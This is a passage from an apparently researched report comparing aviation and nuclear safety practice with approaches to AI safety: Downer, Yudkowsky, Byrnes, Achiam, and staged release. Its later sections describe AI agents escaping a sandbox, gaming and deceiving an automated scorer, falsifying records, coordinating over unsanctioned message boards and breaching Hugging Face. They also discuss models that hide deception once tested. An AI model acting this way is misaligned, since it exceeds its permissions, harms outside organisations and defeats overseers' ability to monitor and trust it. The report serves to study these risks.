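The Aloha accident may have been easier to foresee than this account suggests. Engineers already knew that some early 737s had bonding flaws that led to cracks, and investigators criticised the airline's maintenance. An analyst who asked what would happen if many small cracks grew side by side might have found the danger. Downer accepts that others may read the accident differently, and that many accidents, perhaps most, come from organisational errors rather than false technical beliefs. His general point does not depend on Aloha. It is that every test rests on assumptions, some of which will be wrong, and that some of these errors will stay hidden until something breaks.

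Leveson could agree with all of this, since she also denies that anyone can show an analysis is complete. She and Downer disagree about how much a good analysis is likely to miss, and an argument about the limits of knowledge cannot settle that.

### Concorde and nuclear reactors

If Downer is right, an airliner that departs sharply from the usual design should be less safe. The supersonic Concorde flew more than twice as fast as any airliner in use today, which required a new wing shape, unusual landing gear and heat-resistant alloys. It also cruised at altitudes new to passenger aircraft. Only 14 entered service. They flew from 1976 to 2003 and had one fatal crash, near Paris in July 2000.

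Concorde had one fatal crash in 27 years, but Downer points out that it made only about 50,000 flights in all. At the usual airliner rate of one fatal crash per ten million flights, the chance of any fatal crash in that many flights would have been about one in 200. A single accident is not enough to give a precise rate, but Concorde was very probably much more dangerous than ordinary airliners.

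It is harder to show that novelty was the reason. Downer mentions that Concorde housed its engines in pairs, which contributed to the crash and which regulations forbid in other airliners. So the industry already knew the danger of pairing engines, and the authorities approved Concorde anyway. Downer thinks they would probably have refused without the enormous British and French political investment in the project.

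He also compares airliners with nuclear reactors, and wrote *The Aviation Paradox* partly to answer people who say that if engineers can build safe airliners, they can build safe reactors. About 400 commercial reactors were operating in 2011. Even if all of them had run without an accident since the beginning of the nuclear age, their total hours would have been about a tenth of the number needed to confirm the reliability that regulators require.

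Reactors also vary much more than airliners. They use several physical principles, each type has gone through generations of redesign, and builders adapt individual plants to local earthquake and flood risks. After the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts stressed that those designs had little bearing on plants elsewhere. Downer replies that, by that reasoning, other plants' years without accidents would be irrelevant too.

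Nuclear engineers learn from accidents, but the lessons that carry over tend to be general, such as not putting all the backup generators underground. Nuclear regulators therefore have to rely on tests and models, whereas aviation regulators only appear to. Downer notes that serious nuclear accidents have been more frequent than official estimates implied. He suggests that governments stop treating a meltdown as too unlikely to plan for. They could study its consequences, prepare to evacuate people after a large release and not just a small leak, and reconsider building several reactors on one site.

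Downer thinks other industries can learn something from aviation. In a review of a book on airline safety, Downer writes that operating theatres and reactor control rooms could make better use of their near misses. Such places can copy aviation's habit of investigating near misses without having its huge number of similar flights, though they should expect to gain less from it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

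The Boeing 737 first appeared in 1967, and by the time of the MAX it had one of the longest service records of any airliner. According to the University of Michigan's *Boeing 737 Max*, the FAA approved the MAX under a more relaxed process for existing technology because it assumed the plane was largely the same as earlier 737s.

But the MAX had larger engines, which Boeing had to mount further forward because the 737 sits low to the ground. This sometimes made the nose pitch up, so Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that could push it down. The Congressional Research Service's *Cockpit Automation, Flight Systems Complexity, and Aircraft Certification* describes concern that MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, although the aircraft had two. Most pilots did not know that MCAS existed.

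Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157. In both crashes, MCAS had wrongly pushed the nose down. The MAX was then grounded for 21 months (Sterman and Quinn, 2023, *Boeing's 737 MAX 8 Disasters*).

The 737 MAX seems to count against Downer, because half a century of service with a stable design did not prevent two crashes in less than five months. His supporters can reply that the record covered the old 737 and not MCAS, so the aircraft failed in a part of the design that had changed. This is a fair reply, but it makes the principle difficult to apply, because engineers would have to know in advance which changes are small enough for the old record to remain valid. Downer writes that regulators can never perfectly define a "light modification". The 737's long record also did some harm, because it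 helped to justify less scrutiny of MCAS, which had no record.

Design stability also helped cause the problem. Boeing kept the low frame from the 1960s, so the new engines did not fit in the usual place. A new aircraft with more room under its wings might not have needed MCAS, although it would have brought other untested features. Keeping an old design preserves its limitations along with the lessons learned from it, and engineers sometimes have to add something new to work around those limitations.

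Downer attributes the MAX crashes to avoidable design shortcomings rather than treating them as epistemic accidents. He sees them as signs of decline at Boeing, along with the January 2024 incident in which a panel blew out of a MAX 9 in flight, apparently because someone had failed to fit its bolts. He argues that an airliner's reliability depends on managers who are willing to pay for caution that they cannot justify with numbers, and that no regulator can fully enforce this. On his account, a manufacturer can keep a stable design and still lose the habits that made it safe.

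If the crashes were avoidable, they support Leveson's view at least as much as Downer's. One of the four STPA questions is whether giving a command could create a hazard. Applied to MCAS, it leads directly to the case in which the software pushes the nose down during normal flight, and a faulty sensor is an obvious possible cause. An analyst could have seen this without any service experience. But the right question is easier to ask after two crashes, and a company under commercial pressure might have dismissed the answer.

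The MAX also shows how slowly recursive practice can work. As with the Comet, a second aircraft crashed before the lessons of the first crash had made the rest of the fleet safe.

### What this would mean for AI

In *On Ignorance and Apocalypse*, Downer (2019) extends his argument to new hazardous technologies, "be they bombs or bacteria". His example is a soil bacterium that a German company modified in the 1990s to turn crop waste into alcohol. When researchers in Oregon added it to ordinary soil, the wheat growing there died within two weeks. Initial tests for the US Environmental Protection Agency could not have revealed the danger because they used sterile soil, which lacked the organisms that the bacterium affected.

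Scientists dispute how close this came to a disaster, and the lead researcher withdrew a claim that the agency had formally approved field trials. The story also supports Downer's conclusion less well than he suggests. It is a good example of an unrepresentative test, but other researchers found the flaw with a more realistic test before anyone had released the bacterium.

Downer does not mention AI in that chapter. What follows is this report's application of his argument to AI.

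AI developers have plenty of operating experience, measured in hours of use. If each of the 700 million people who use leading AI systems every week spent an hour and a half with them, the total would pass a billion hours in a week. Copies of the same model are also more alike than any two aircraft. AI mainly lacks design stability, because each model is used only briefly before a different one replaces it. Most of those hours are also low-stakes use, which reveals little about how an agent would behave if it controlled a company's infrastructure.

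Recursive practice is also harder with AI. Once investigators understood the Comet crashes, engineers could change the shape of the windows. AI developers can train a model to stop producing a harmful output, but they may not know whether they have corrected the underlying problem or only the cases they tested, because the model's workings are hard to trace.

By Downer's reasoning, no amount of testing would justify claiming that a new frontier model is as reliable as an airliner. A developer who needed that level of reliability would have to keep one model almost unchanged for years and use newer models only where failures are tolerable. The developer would give up a lot of capability, because a year-old model is far behind the best. This approach would also help little with a loss of control, because there may be no real setting, as there was with military aircraft, where people could learn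 from the failure and tolerate the damage.

His advice about reactors is easier to apply. A developer who cannot know how likely a failure is can still assume it will happen and limit the damage, for example by restricting what an agent can access or making its changes easy to reverse.

Some lessons from AI incidents may also last. *From Blade Runners to Tin Kickers*, by Carl Macrae, who studies organisational behaviour at the University of Nottingham, examines what the governance of AI safety should learn from air crash investigators. A finding that a company had been too slow to approve a shutdown would remain useful through many changes of model, whereas findings about how one model responds to a certain kind of prompt may be useless within a year.

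### Replies to Downer

Downer discusses two other scholars of engineering, Constant and the engineer Walter Vincenti, who think such doubts about tests are exaggerated. Vincenti argues that engineers want useful knowledge and can do without perfect certainty, and Constant observes that "most of our stuff works most of the time". Downer agrees, citing pocket computers and rockets that land on floating barges, but replies that these products do not have to be as reliable as an airliner. Engineers would be pleased with a new rocket that landed safely 99 times out of 100, but an airliner with that record would crash within weeks.

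This reply also applies to novel systems that have worked the first time, because a few successes are consistent with a failure rate of one in a hundred as well as one in a billion. But it limits what Downer can claim, since analysis and testing may well be enough where people can tolerate occasional failures, as they can in much of what they now do with AI. His argument matters most for the few uses in which a single failure could be catastrophic.

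The use of composite materials in airliners is harder to reconcile with Downer's argument. Rebecca Slayton and Graham Spinardi found that many aviation engineers regarded the move to composites as a radical innovation. If those engineers were right, manufacturers made a radical change without the loss of reliability that we would expect from Downer's argument. Downer answers that the engineers' reaction only shows how conservative the industry is. This answer is too convenient, because if every successful innovation counts as a small one, no airliner could prove him wrong. A fair test would require researchers to settle on a measure of novelty before they know how the aircraft performs, and Downer admits that innovativeness is hard to measure.

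Aviation's safety may also have other causes. Pilot training, air traffic control and weather forecasting all improved during the same decades, and crashes are so bad for business that manufacturers and airlines have unusually strong reasons to prevent them. Downer does not deny that careful analysis was vital, but he does deny that it could have been enough without operating experience. His evidence comes from individual cases, however, and Concorde and nuclear reactors differ from ordinary airliners in many ways besides the stability of their designs. These cases make it plausible that stable designs contributed a great deal to the safety of airliners, but they cannot show how much.

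## The view that success on the first attempt needs deep understanding

The learning from crashes that Downer describes depends on people surviving to investigate them. Some of the researchers most worried about advanced AI think its worst failure would leave nobody alive to do so. They do not trust ordinary hazard analysis to replace that learning, because analysts can miss hazards. If a single missed hazard could kill everyone, developers need good reasons to expect a system to work, and these researchers think developers can get those reasons only by understanding the system deeply before they run it.

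### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made this argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect disaster. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Yudkowsky's third point is that developers must get alignment right on the "first critical try", by which he means the first time they run an AI so capable that it would kill everyone if its goals were wrong. Developers can learn from their mistakes with weaker systems because people survive them, but a large enough mistake with this AI would leave no one alive to learn from it.

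Yudkowsky thinks most of the danger comes from this fact. He expects that with unlimited retries people would work out within a hundred years which ideas succeed, so he does not call the problem unsolvable. He would accept, without proof of safety, a powerful and useful AI that had less than an even chance of killing a billion people. This standard is far lower than the FAA's standard of a billion flight hours, but he does not expect current methods to meet it.

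Yudkowsky's pessimism also depends on the claim that lessons from weak systems will not carry over to strong ones. Developers cannot let an AI act in lethal situations and penalise the fatal results, so they have to train it in safe conditions and hope that its good behaviour persists in dangerous ones. He expects greater intelligence to open up new options and new ways of thinking, so some problems would appear only at the dangerous level, or return there after seeming to be fixed. One example is an AI that behaves well to deceive its developers. Another is an AI with a real opportunity to kill and replace its programmers, which no weak system has.

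Developers could try to provoke such problems early and practise solving them in a laboratory. Yudkowsky accepts that this would help, but only if they foresee all the important problems, produce them in a weak system, and find solutions that still work in a strong one. Developers cannot demonstrate that they have met the first condition, because no hazard analysis can be shown to be complete.

The argument depends on the premise that a misaligned AI at this level would kill everyone. Yudkowsky supports this premise by reasoning about what a far more intelligent system could do, and there is no direct evidence to check it against. If the first dangerous AIs kill many people but leave the survivors in control, developers will get some retries. But few people would choose to learn from such disasters, so even the weaker premise that failure would kill many people gives developers a strong reason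 to want success on the first attempt.

### Hardware that had to work the first time

Engineers sometimes build new things that work on the first attempt. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, describes how they do it in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* From 2015 to 2021 he was a physicist at an engineering firm where colleagues built guidance systems for nuclear missiles and a sensor for use inside the Sun's corona, its outer atmosphere. He did not work directly on these projects and does not claim to be an expert.

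The engineers start with an exact specification. For a sensor, it might require measuring a certain quantity every few milliseconds, with error below a stated limit. They also establish what temperatures, vibrations and loads the device has to withstand, and whether anyone will try to sabotage it. They then build models that predict the performance of the whole device from the tolerances of its components. Because the models include component failures, they also show where the device needs spare parts, safety margins or regular inspections.

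Byrnes stresses that the tests exist to check these models. Suppose a model predicts that a part will reach 900 degrees, and in the test it reaches 950 and survives. A result of only "pass" would hide the discrepancy, but an engineer who sees both numbers knows that the model has left something out. Comparing many such measurements with predictions lets a team find problems that nobody thought to look for. Ordinarily, nobody relies on the device until the results of realistic full-scale tests also match the predictions.

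A full-scale test of the corona sensor was impossible. It flew on NASA's Parker Solar Probe, and Byrnes reports that it worked very well. He does not name the sensor, but his description fits the Solar Probe Cup, which collects particles streaming from the Sun.

The cup's engineers tested everything they could on the ground. At the probe's closest approach, sunlight is about 520 times as intense as at the Earth's distance, according to *Environmental Testing of the Solar Probe Cup* (2021), a set of presentation slides. The team heated samples of the cup's materials in a French solar furnace to measure their properties, and revised its thermal models many times. NASA's *Faraday Cup Bests Sun Simulator* (2018) describes how researchers heated a model of the cup to more than 3,000 degrees Fahrenheit (about 1,650 degrees Celsius) and later tested the cup in a home-made Sun simulator. *Testing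 the Solar Probe Cup, an Instrument Designed to Touch the Sun* adds that the preparations included tests with the kinds of ions and electrons the cup would measure. The probe entered the corona on April 28, 2021, and data from the cup helped scientists confirm this, according to Nanowerk's *Spacecraft enters the Sun's corona for the first time in history* (2021).

The spacecraft moved closer to the Sun over several orbits, so the team had readings from milder passes before the cup reached the corona, although nobody could have repaired it. One success is also weak evidence that the cup was as reliable as an airliner, but Yudkowsky asks for much less, a better-than-even chance of success on the first attempt, and the cup is a reasonable precedent for that. It was a favourable case, though, because heat and light follow well-known laws and the Sun does not adapt to get past an engineer's precautions.

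### An AI that runs a company

Byrnes then tries to apply the same practices to an AGI told to make $250 billion the way Jeff Bezos did, by founding and running an innovative company. He chooses this example because he sees an enormous economic incentive to build AI that can do this without human help.

Nobody could write an exact specification for the AI. When Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody could have written instructions for running a modern cloud computing business, because no such business existed. The AI would likewise carry out tasks that nobody can yet describe, using methods that nobody has yet invented. It would also act too fast and on too large a scale for people to judge each decision. Byrnes points out that the AI's value would come from these abilities, since an owner who could write down the right decision for every situation would have much less need of it.

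The engineers could not describe the environment either, because the AI and others like it would be changing that environment. They also could not build the predictive models. An engineer can use the measured properties of tungsten to calculate how hot a tungsten grid will get, but nobody can calculate how a frontier model will behave from the billions of numbers inside it. Without a prediction to compare results with, testers learn only whether the system passed or failed, which Byrnes's colleagues considered inadequate.

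Byrnes concludes that high-reliability engineering is still relevant to AGI. He argues that at some point AGIs will be spreading around the world, inventing new technologies and getting their first opportunity to seize power irreversibly. Their decisions will have to be acceptable that first time, just as the sensor had to work on its first trip into the corona. He thinks the engineers' practices offer the only chance of achieving this, and even with them he expects the task to be very difficult.

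Byrnes suggests that the specification might have to describe an AI's motives or disposition instead of its actions, but he admits he does not know how to write such a specification or test an AI against it. He adds that AI companies generally lack the ability, culture, time and even desire to do this kind of engineering. His account helps developers identify what they do not know more than it helps them decide what to do next.

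### Why passing smaller tests may not be enough

Byrnes disputes the idea that gradual progress in AI might let developers do without deep understanding by testing each version and correcting its faults before building the next. He replies that they would still face a distribution shift, a systematic difference between the conditions in which a system is tested and those in which it is used. He contrasts a safe test environment with a world of millions of AGIs that think very fast, coordinate with each other and keep learning for the equivalent of centuries of human experience. Developers cannot reproduce that world in a sandbox, however slowly they approach it.

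His analogy is a nuclear weapon that might set fire to the atmosphere. Testing smaller bombs first, raising the yield by a tenth of the planned amount each time, would not make the full-sized bomb safe to test. A harmless test shows only that a bomb of that size is safe, and the first bomb large enough to ignite the atmosphere would kill everyone.

Scientists on the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic bomb might get hot enough to fuse the nitrogen in the air. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), by a former ExxonMobil engineer, recounts that one of them, Arthur Compton, decided to leave the project if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was above three in a million. The scientists understood the physics well enough to calculate the answer before the first test, so they could rely entirely on understanding instead of experience.

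The analogy is convincing for tests whose only result is a pass. But a physicist who measured the temperature and heat loss of a small explosion could compare the results with theory and learn something about a larger one. Byrnes says engineers should use tests this way. AI developers may also get warnings that bomb designers would not. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that during cybersecurity evaluations, its models had escaped the controls meant to isolate them. They then broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI called the incident a warning shot, and people were able to study it afterward.

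Such warnings help only if people can see them. The MIRI engineer distinguishes evident failures, which operators notice in normal use, from hidden ones, which they do not. A driver soon notices a flat tyre but may not discover a flat spare until it is needed. AI developers sometimes test whether a model will deceive its trainers when it could gain by doing so. If they find deception and train the model to pass that test, it may become more honest or it may become better at recognising tests and hiding what it does, and its scores could look the same in both cases.

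Training can therefore hide a failure that was previously visible. If the warnings stop, developers who cannot examine a model's reasoning in some other way will not know whether they have fixed the problem or hidden it. This is a stronger reason to want deep understanding than the bomb analogy, because it applies even if AI improves slowly and no single test is fatal.

### What a safety engineer would have to define

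Austin Long, a PhD student in the safety assurance community at the University of York, raises a related difficulty in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (2026). Long describes safety assurance as the process by which designers convince themselves and others that a system is acceptably safe. It begins when development starts and continues until the system is retired.

The designers first have to draw a system boundary around the parts of the world they will treat as the system, usually the parts they control. If they draw it too narrowly, nobody will address some of the risks they are responsible for, but a wider boundary can make them responsible for risks they cannot control. They also have to specify the operational design domain (the conditions in which they claim the system is safe) and define harm. They usually concentrate on harm from intended use and set aside deliberate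 misuse.

Long argues that anyone who tries to do this for advanced AI quickly runs into unsolved scientific problems. In his view, these are the problems of agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are and how they reason and pursue goals. For example, researchers study agents that are part of the environment they reason about, which makes it hard to say where the agent ends and the environment begins.

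This became a practical question in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's models turned an internal server for software packages into a message board and used it to share discoveries between runs that should have been independent. Autio (2026), in *Agent-Boundary Uncertainty*, asks what "the agent" was. It could have been the trained model, one running copy, that copy with its memory and tools, or the whole group of copies that communicated through the server. The answer affects what a developer should fix. An evaluator who treated a single copy as the agent would have had no reason to look for the message board.

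A safety engineer could reply that the boundary should have been wider. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (2025), a paper from the York community, already treats safety as a property of the whole system in its context. A wider boundary would have helped OpenAI, but an AI that can create its own communication channels can extend the system after the engineers have drawn the boundary.

The operating conditions of an AI that runs a company are equally hard to specify in advance, because its job is to change them. Harm is also difficult to define when an AI works by influencing people. If it persuades a million customers to change how they invest their savings, it may be giving good advice or manipulating them, and engineers have no agreed test to distinguish the two. Setting aside deliberate misuse also leaves a gap, because an AI with the wrong goals could cause harm while its owners used it as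 intended.

None of this prevents useful work on more limited systems. Carlucci and colleagues found a plausible weakness in a company's shutdown procedure without a theory of what an agent is. Long's objection becomes more serious as an AI gains more freedom to choose its methods and surroundings. *Embedded agency as a lens on LLM systems* expresses doubt that anyone can give strong safety assurances for systems that nobody designed for formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification. It also expresses doubt that such assurances will arrive in time, even if they are possible.

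### The case for ordinary safety practice

Joshua Achiam, a researcher who became OpenAI's head of mission alignment, called the wholesale rejection of safety practices common in other engineering fields one of the dumbest mistakes that very smart people had ever made. In March 2021, he wrote that if AI developers adopted these practices, "we'll get there". He wanted developers to identify and rank hazards and make the analysis clear to others. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz collected his public comments in *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis*.

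Achiam also wanted detailed specifications, perhaps hundreds of pages long, setting out the behaviour and acceptable errors for each use of AI. For an AI that makes financial decisions, he would ask how to stop it from causing huge losses and how to limit what it spends on its own computing power. He thought general questions, such as how to detect a power-seeking AI, were useless compared with this kind of detail.

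The disagreement is partly about the size of the risk. Achiam believes that AI could cause human extinction, but he put the chance of everyone being dead within ten years at about one in a million. Compton would have stayed on the Manhattan Project at those odds. The MIRI engineer uses 5 to 10 per cent for the risk of human extinction from AI, which was the median in a 2023 survey of AI experts, and personally considers the risk much higher. The two estimates cover different periods, but that explains little of the gap. Someone who accepts Achiam's estimate has much less reason to insist on deep understanding before developers proceed.

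Byrnes sees some truth in Achiam's criticism but thinks it applies to OpenAI and the other companies racing to build AGI, which in his view are not doing the engineering the task requires. He considers long specifications a waste of time, and for the same reason he rejects the claim that an AGI needs only a list of things it must not do, such as break the law. He argues that an AI following the letter of the list will find loopholes however long the list is, while for an AI following the spirit, a single instruction not to do bad things would work as well as 300 pages. Either way, he says, nobody yet knows how to make the AI obey reliably.

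This answer is right about obedience but gives too little weight to detailed rules. Even a well-meaning employee needs to know what counts as a conflict of interest, and an AI that wanted to follow the spirit of the rules could still misjudge what people wanted. Detailed rules also give testers something to check, but they do not show that an AI will follow them in situations unlike any of the tests, which is Byrnes's main concern.

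Commenters on Byrnes's post suggest ways to control an AI without specifying its behaviour. One recommends STPA because its users specify the outcomes they want to avoid. Another proposes reliable limits on electricity and computing power, including a switch that could cut the power to a data centre. Engineers understand switches far better than they understand AI models, so they could test one thoroughly. But someone would have to decide to use the switch in time, and it would do little against an AI that had already copied itself elsewhere.

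A different proposal is to make AI highly reliable at narrow tasks, such as resisting certain kinds of attack 99.99 per cent of the time. Byrnes compares this to designing a car for a warm, dry indoor track at less than 10 kilometres an hour. The car might be 99.99 per cent reliable there and useless at high speed in cold rain. He accepts that language models can become very reliable at a specific task in a specific setting, but considers them less robust, meaning they may fail when the setting changes. He notes that, despite years of work, nobody has built a model that users cannot trick into ignoring its restrictions.

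The proposal may still work for people willing to keep to narrow, safe tasks. Another commenter argues that narrow AI could be extremely useful, for example by producing mathematical proofs that people can verify or writing software inside a sandbox. Yudkowsky objects that a cautious developer who keeps to such tasks does not stop another developer from building the dangerous system some months later. Narrow uses, even if safe in themselves, therefore protect everyone only if all developers keep to them.

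The remaining proposal is redundancy. A commenter who has worked on high-reliability computer systems points out that a company would run a data centre full of AIs, and that if 99.9 per cent of them were aligned, engineers could use known methods for building a reliable system from unreliable parts. Suppose three AIs check each decision, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of approving a disastrous one. If their errors are independent, all three will approve a disastrous decision one time in a billion. But if one in a hundred of each AI's errors comes from a flaw all three share, the chance is at least one in 100,000, or 10,000 times higher.

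Copies of one model share their training, much as the two computers on Ariane 5 shared their software, so a distribution shift would affect all of them at once. The Hugging Face incident also showed that AIs can cooperate when their developers expect them to work separately. Models from different developers would probably share fewer flaws. But nobody could know how many flaws they shared in a new situation without experience of that situation or the understanding that Byrnes says is missing.

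Mowshowitz considers ordinary safety practices necessary but doubts that they will be enough, unless perhaps they show developers that they need to stop. The MIRI engineer also links safety practices to stopping, writing that mature industries do not begin an operation if they cannot guarantee its safety to the required level. If the risk is anywhere near the survey figure, a developer who strictly followed Achiam's advice might therefore reach the same conclusion as Byrnes's argument, that nobody should run the system yet. The engineer guesses that an international ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would cut the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and that a massive investment in alignment research would cut it by another factor of 10. If the risk started at 5 per cent, the two measures together would leave it at about 50 in a million even if the ban cut it by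 a factor of 100. That is still well above the limit that Compton set for himself.

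## The view that AI can be made safe through staged release

Supporters of staged release agree with Byrnes that nobody can look inside a frontier model and predict what it will do in a new situation. They conclude that developers should learn from the model's use, starting with few people and low stakes, and correct the faults they find before releasing it more widely. OpenAI calls this practice iterative deployment.

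The view had its first hard test in 2026, when models from at least three companies got into other organisations' computer systems without permission. Developers now have a record of failures to learn from, as aircraft engineers did after the Comet airliner crashes. How much they have learned depends on how the failures were discovered and what the companies did next.

### The case for trial and error

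The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the general argument in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted trial and error with "trial without error", the rule that nobody may try a new technology until its makers have shown that it will do no harm. He thought this rule was self-defeating, because people learn much of what a technology does only by using it. The rule also preserves existing dangers, since many new technologies are safer than the ones they replace. For example, if a regulator delays a good medicine for five years, patients avoid its side effects but continue to suffer from the disease it treats.

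Wildavsky distinguished anticipation, the attempt to prevent dangers, from resilience, the ability to cope with them once they appear. He accepted that anticipation makes sense when people know a danger well and know how to prevent it. When they don't, they are likely to guard against the wrong thing, and he thought they would do better to build general knowledge and resources that help with any surprise.

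Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, take a similar position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform society over decades, because organisations are slow to change how they work and slower still where mistakes are dangerous. That would leave time to find and fix faults. They prefer resilience to policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few hands, and they expect much of the control over AI to come from familiar engineering tools, such as monitoring, fail-safes and strict limits on what each program can access.

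OpenAI's early 2025 statement *How we think about safety and alignment* applies the argument to a single company. OpenAI says it once expected AGI to arrive as a sudden jump, which developers could prepare for only by treating weak systems with far more caution than they seemed to need, as OpenAI did when it held back the language model GPT-2. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, so it thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one.

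If a model's risks become unacceptable, OpenAI may test the model only in secure settings, restrict it to trusted users, or release tools the model has developed instead of the model itself. OpenAI also wants to start work on some dangers before they cause harm, so its policy includes a good deal of what Wildavsky called anticipation.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history, according to Fortune (2025). He argued that the company's statement favoured releasing a model unless somebody had overwhelming evidence of immediate danger. GPT-2 is an odd example of the approach OpenAI says it has left behind, because the company released it in stages, publishing increasingly large versions during 2019. Mowshowitz defends that caution in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. The full model turned out to be harmless, but nobody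 knew this beforehand, and a gradual release let OpenAI find out while it could still turn the model off.

Brundage's complaint suggests that staged release leaves open what evidence a company needs before it widens access. Two companies could both widen access in steps, but one might require evidence of safety before each step while the other went ahead unless it saw evidence of danger. The second would move faster and depend much more on noticing its failures.

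### What trial and error needs

Trial and error makes a technology safer only if someone notices the failures, people can recover from them, early failures resemble later ones, and developers correct each one before taking the next step. Older industries have not always met these conditions. Employees at Loy-Lange noticed the tank leaking on Friday, but nobody took it out of service before it exploded on Monday. At Moerdijk, nobody had corrected the mistaken belief about the catalyst, despite similar incidents at other Shell installations.

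Yudkowsky and Byrnes worry about the recovery condition because nobody can correct a failure that kills everyone. Recovery also matters for smaller harms. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but once it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, it cannot recall the copies that people have downloaded. Publication is therefore the last stage of release, and any faults that appear afterwards have to be ones that society can tolerate.

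Supporters of staged release expect early faults to be small because early systems are weak and few people use them. That is reasonable for common faults. But a fault that appears once in a million sessions has only about a 1 per cent chance of appearing in a trial of 10,000 sessions, and it will appear about ten times a day in a product with 10 million daily sessions. Developers will therefore tend to discover rare faults after many people already rely on the system. People have to be able to recover from failures at the widest stage of release as well as in the first trial.

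How closely later failures resemble earlier ones depends on how smoothly AI improves. OpenAI itself cautions that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Mowshowitz expects abrupt changes that leave old precautions ineffective or unsuited to the new threats, and he thinks several have already happened. He also suspects that safeguards will tend to fail just when failure becomes more dangerous, because the new abilities that increase the danger will also help cause the failure.

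Correcting a fault takes time because developers have to find out what happened, understand why, make a change and check that it works. If they move to the next stage before finishing, the next system may have the same fault and be able to do more damage.

### A failure that OpenAI caught early

Supporters' best example is OpenAI's limited release of a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, and OpenAI gave a limited number of its own staff access while it monitored the results. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes several failures that the company's existing tests had not revealed.

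In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's internal messaging service. The contest's rules called for posting results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the model followed those instead. Its sandbox should have prevented this, but the model kept trying for an hour until it found a way out. Earlier models had stopped at such obstacles.

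OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it and alert the user, because a series of actions can add up to something nobody would approve even if each action looks acceptable. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

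OpenAI's trial with few users revealed a fault that nobody had foreseen, and the company corrected it before widening access. This is very close to what supporters of staged release recommend. However, the evidence comes only from OpenAI, which tested the monitor on the same kinds of failure it had used to design the monitor. The result is therefore weaker evidence of how the monitor would handle new kinds of failure.

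OpenAI also could not fully undo the leak. It quickly closed the post on GitHub, but other contestants had already read it, and several later records in the contest credit its method. The leak did no harm and helped the contestants, but OpenAI would have been just as unable to take back something dangerous if the model had published it.

### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI published that account on July 20, 2026. The next day it disclosed that other models of its own had broken into Hugging Face.

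The breach grew out of a test of how well models can attack software. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, to measure their true ability. The main source on what the models did is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked on the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

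OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a test and intended each to work alone. Some had impossible tasks because the test's designers had not realised that certain flaws in the target software could not be exploited. These agents began looking for ways to cheat, and while doing so some discovered that other agents were working in parallel. About 1,200 agents ended up on a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week.

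At first the messages were mostly questions and requests for help. Then the agents divided up the work of deceiving the automated scorer, and a few handed out assignments to the rest. Some agents ran experiments to get useful information for the group, even though doing so was likely to ruin their own results. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and many of them recognised in their written reasoning that it was outside their task. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined it.

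METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. Within hours of setting up the board, they had found a way to produce the passing answer to any of their tasks. But they believed that the scorer would read the record of their actions and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. They attacked another company to get around this check, which OpenAI had never set up.

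The same mistaken belief led agents to look for ways to falsify their records. METR found false entries in about 7 per cent of the roughly 1,300 records it examined. All of these were obvious, small-scale trials, and the agents always reasoned about fooling the scorer, never people. METR could not rule out that it had missed more skilful falsification.

A trial with one agent, or with ten, might have revealed none of this, because the failure depended on agents finding each other and sharing what they learned. Small trials are a poor guide to large ones when users or agents affect one another, because a developer who widens use tenfold is then testing a different system.

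Smaller failures nevertheless preceded the breach, as supporters of staged release would expect. Agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May. OpenAI told METR that on June 26 a model gained administrator access to the server that later hosted the main board. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. OpenAI accepts in its technical report that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals. The early failures were relevant and mild, but OpenAI ran a larger test before correcting them.

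People recovered from the attack, but OpenAI deserves little of the credit. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test. An organisation with weaker security might have noticed much later or never. Agents also continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after July 13, even though Hugging Face had stopped the attack.

The breach supports one part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument and weakens another. Ordinary security at Hugging Face worked, which is the sort of resilience they recommend. But slow adoption did not protect Hugging Face, because the main model involved was one OpenAI had not released. In staged release, testing is meant to be the safe stage before anyone outside the company is exposed. A model that can get out of its test environment exposes outsiders during the test, so a company needs its safeguards in place before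 the first trial.

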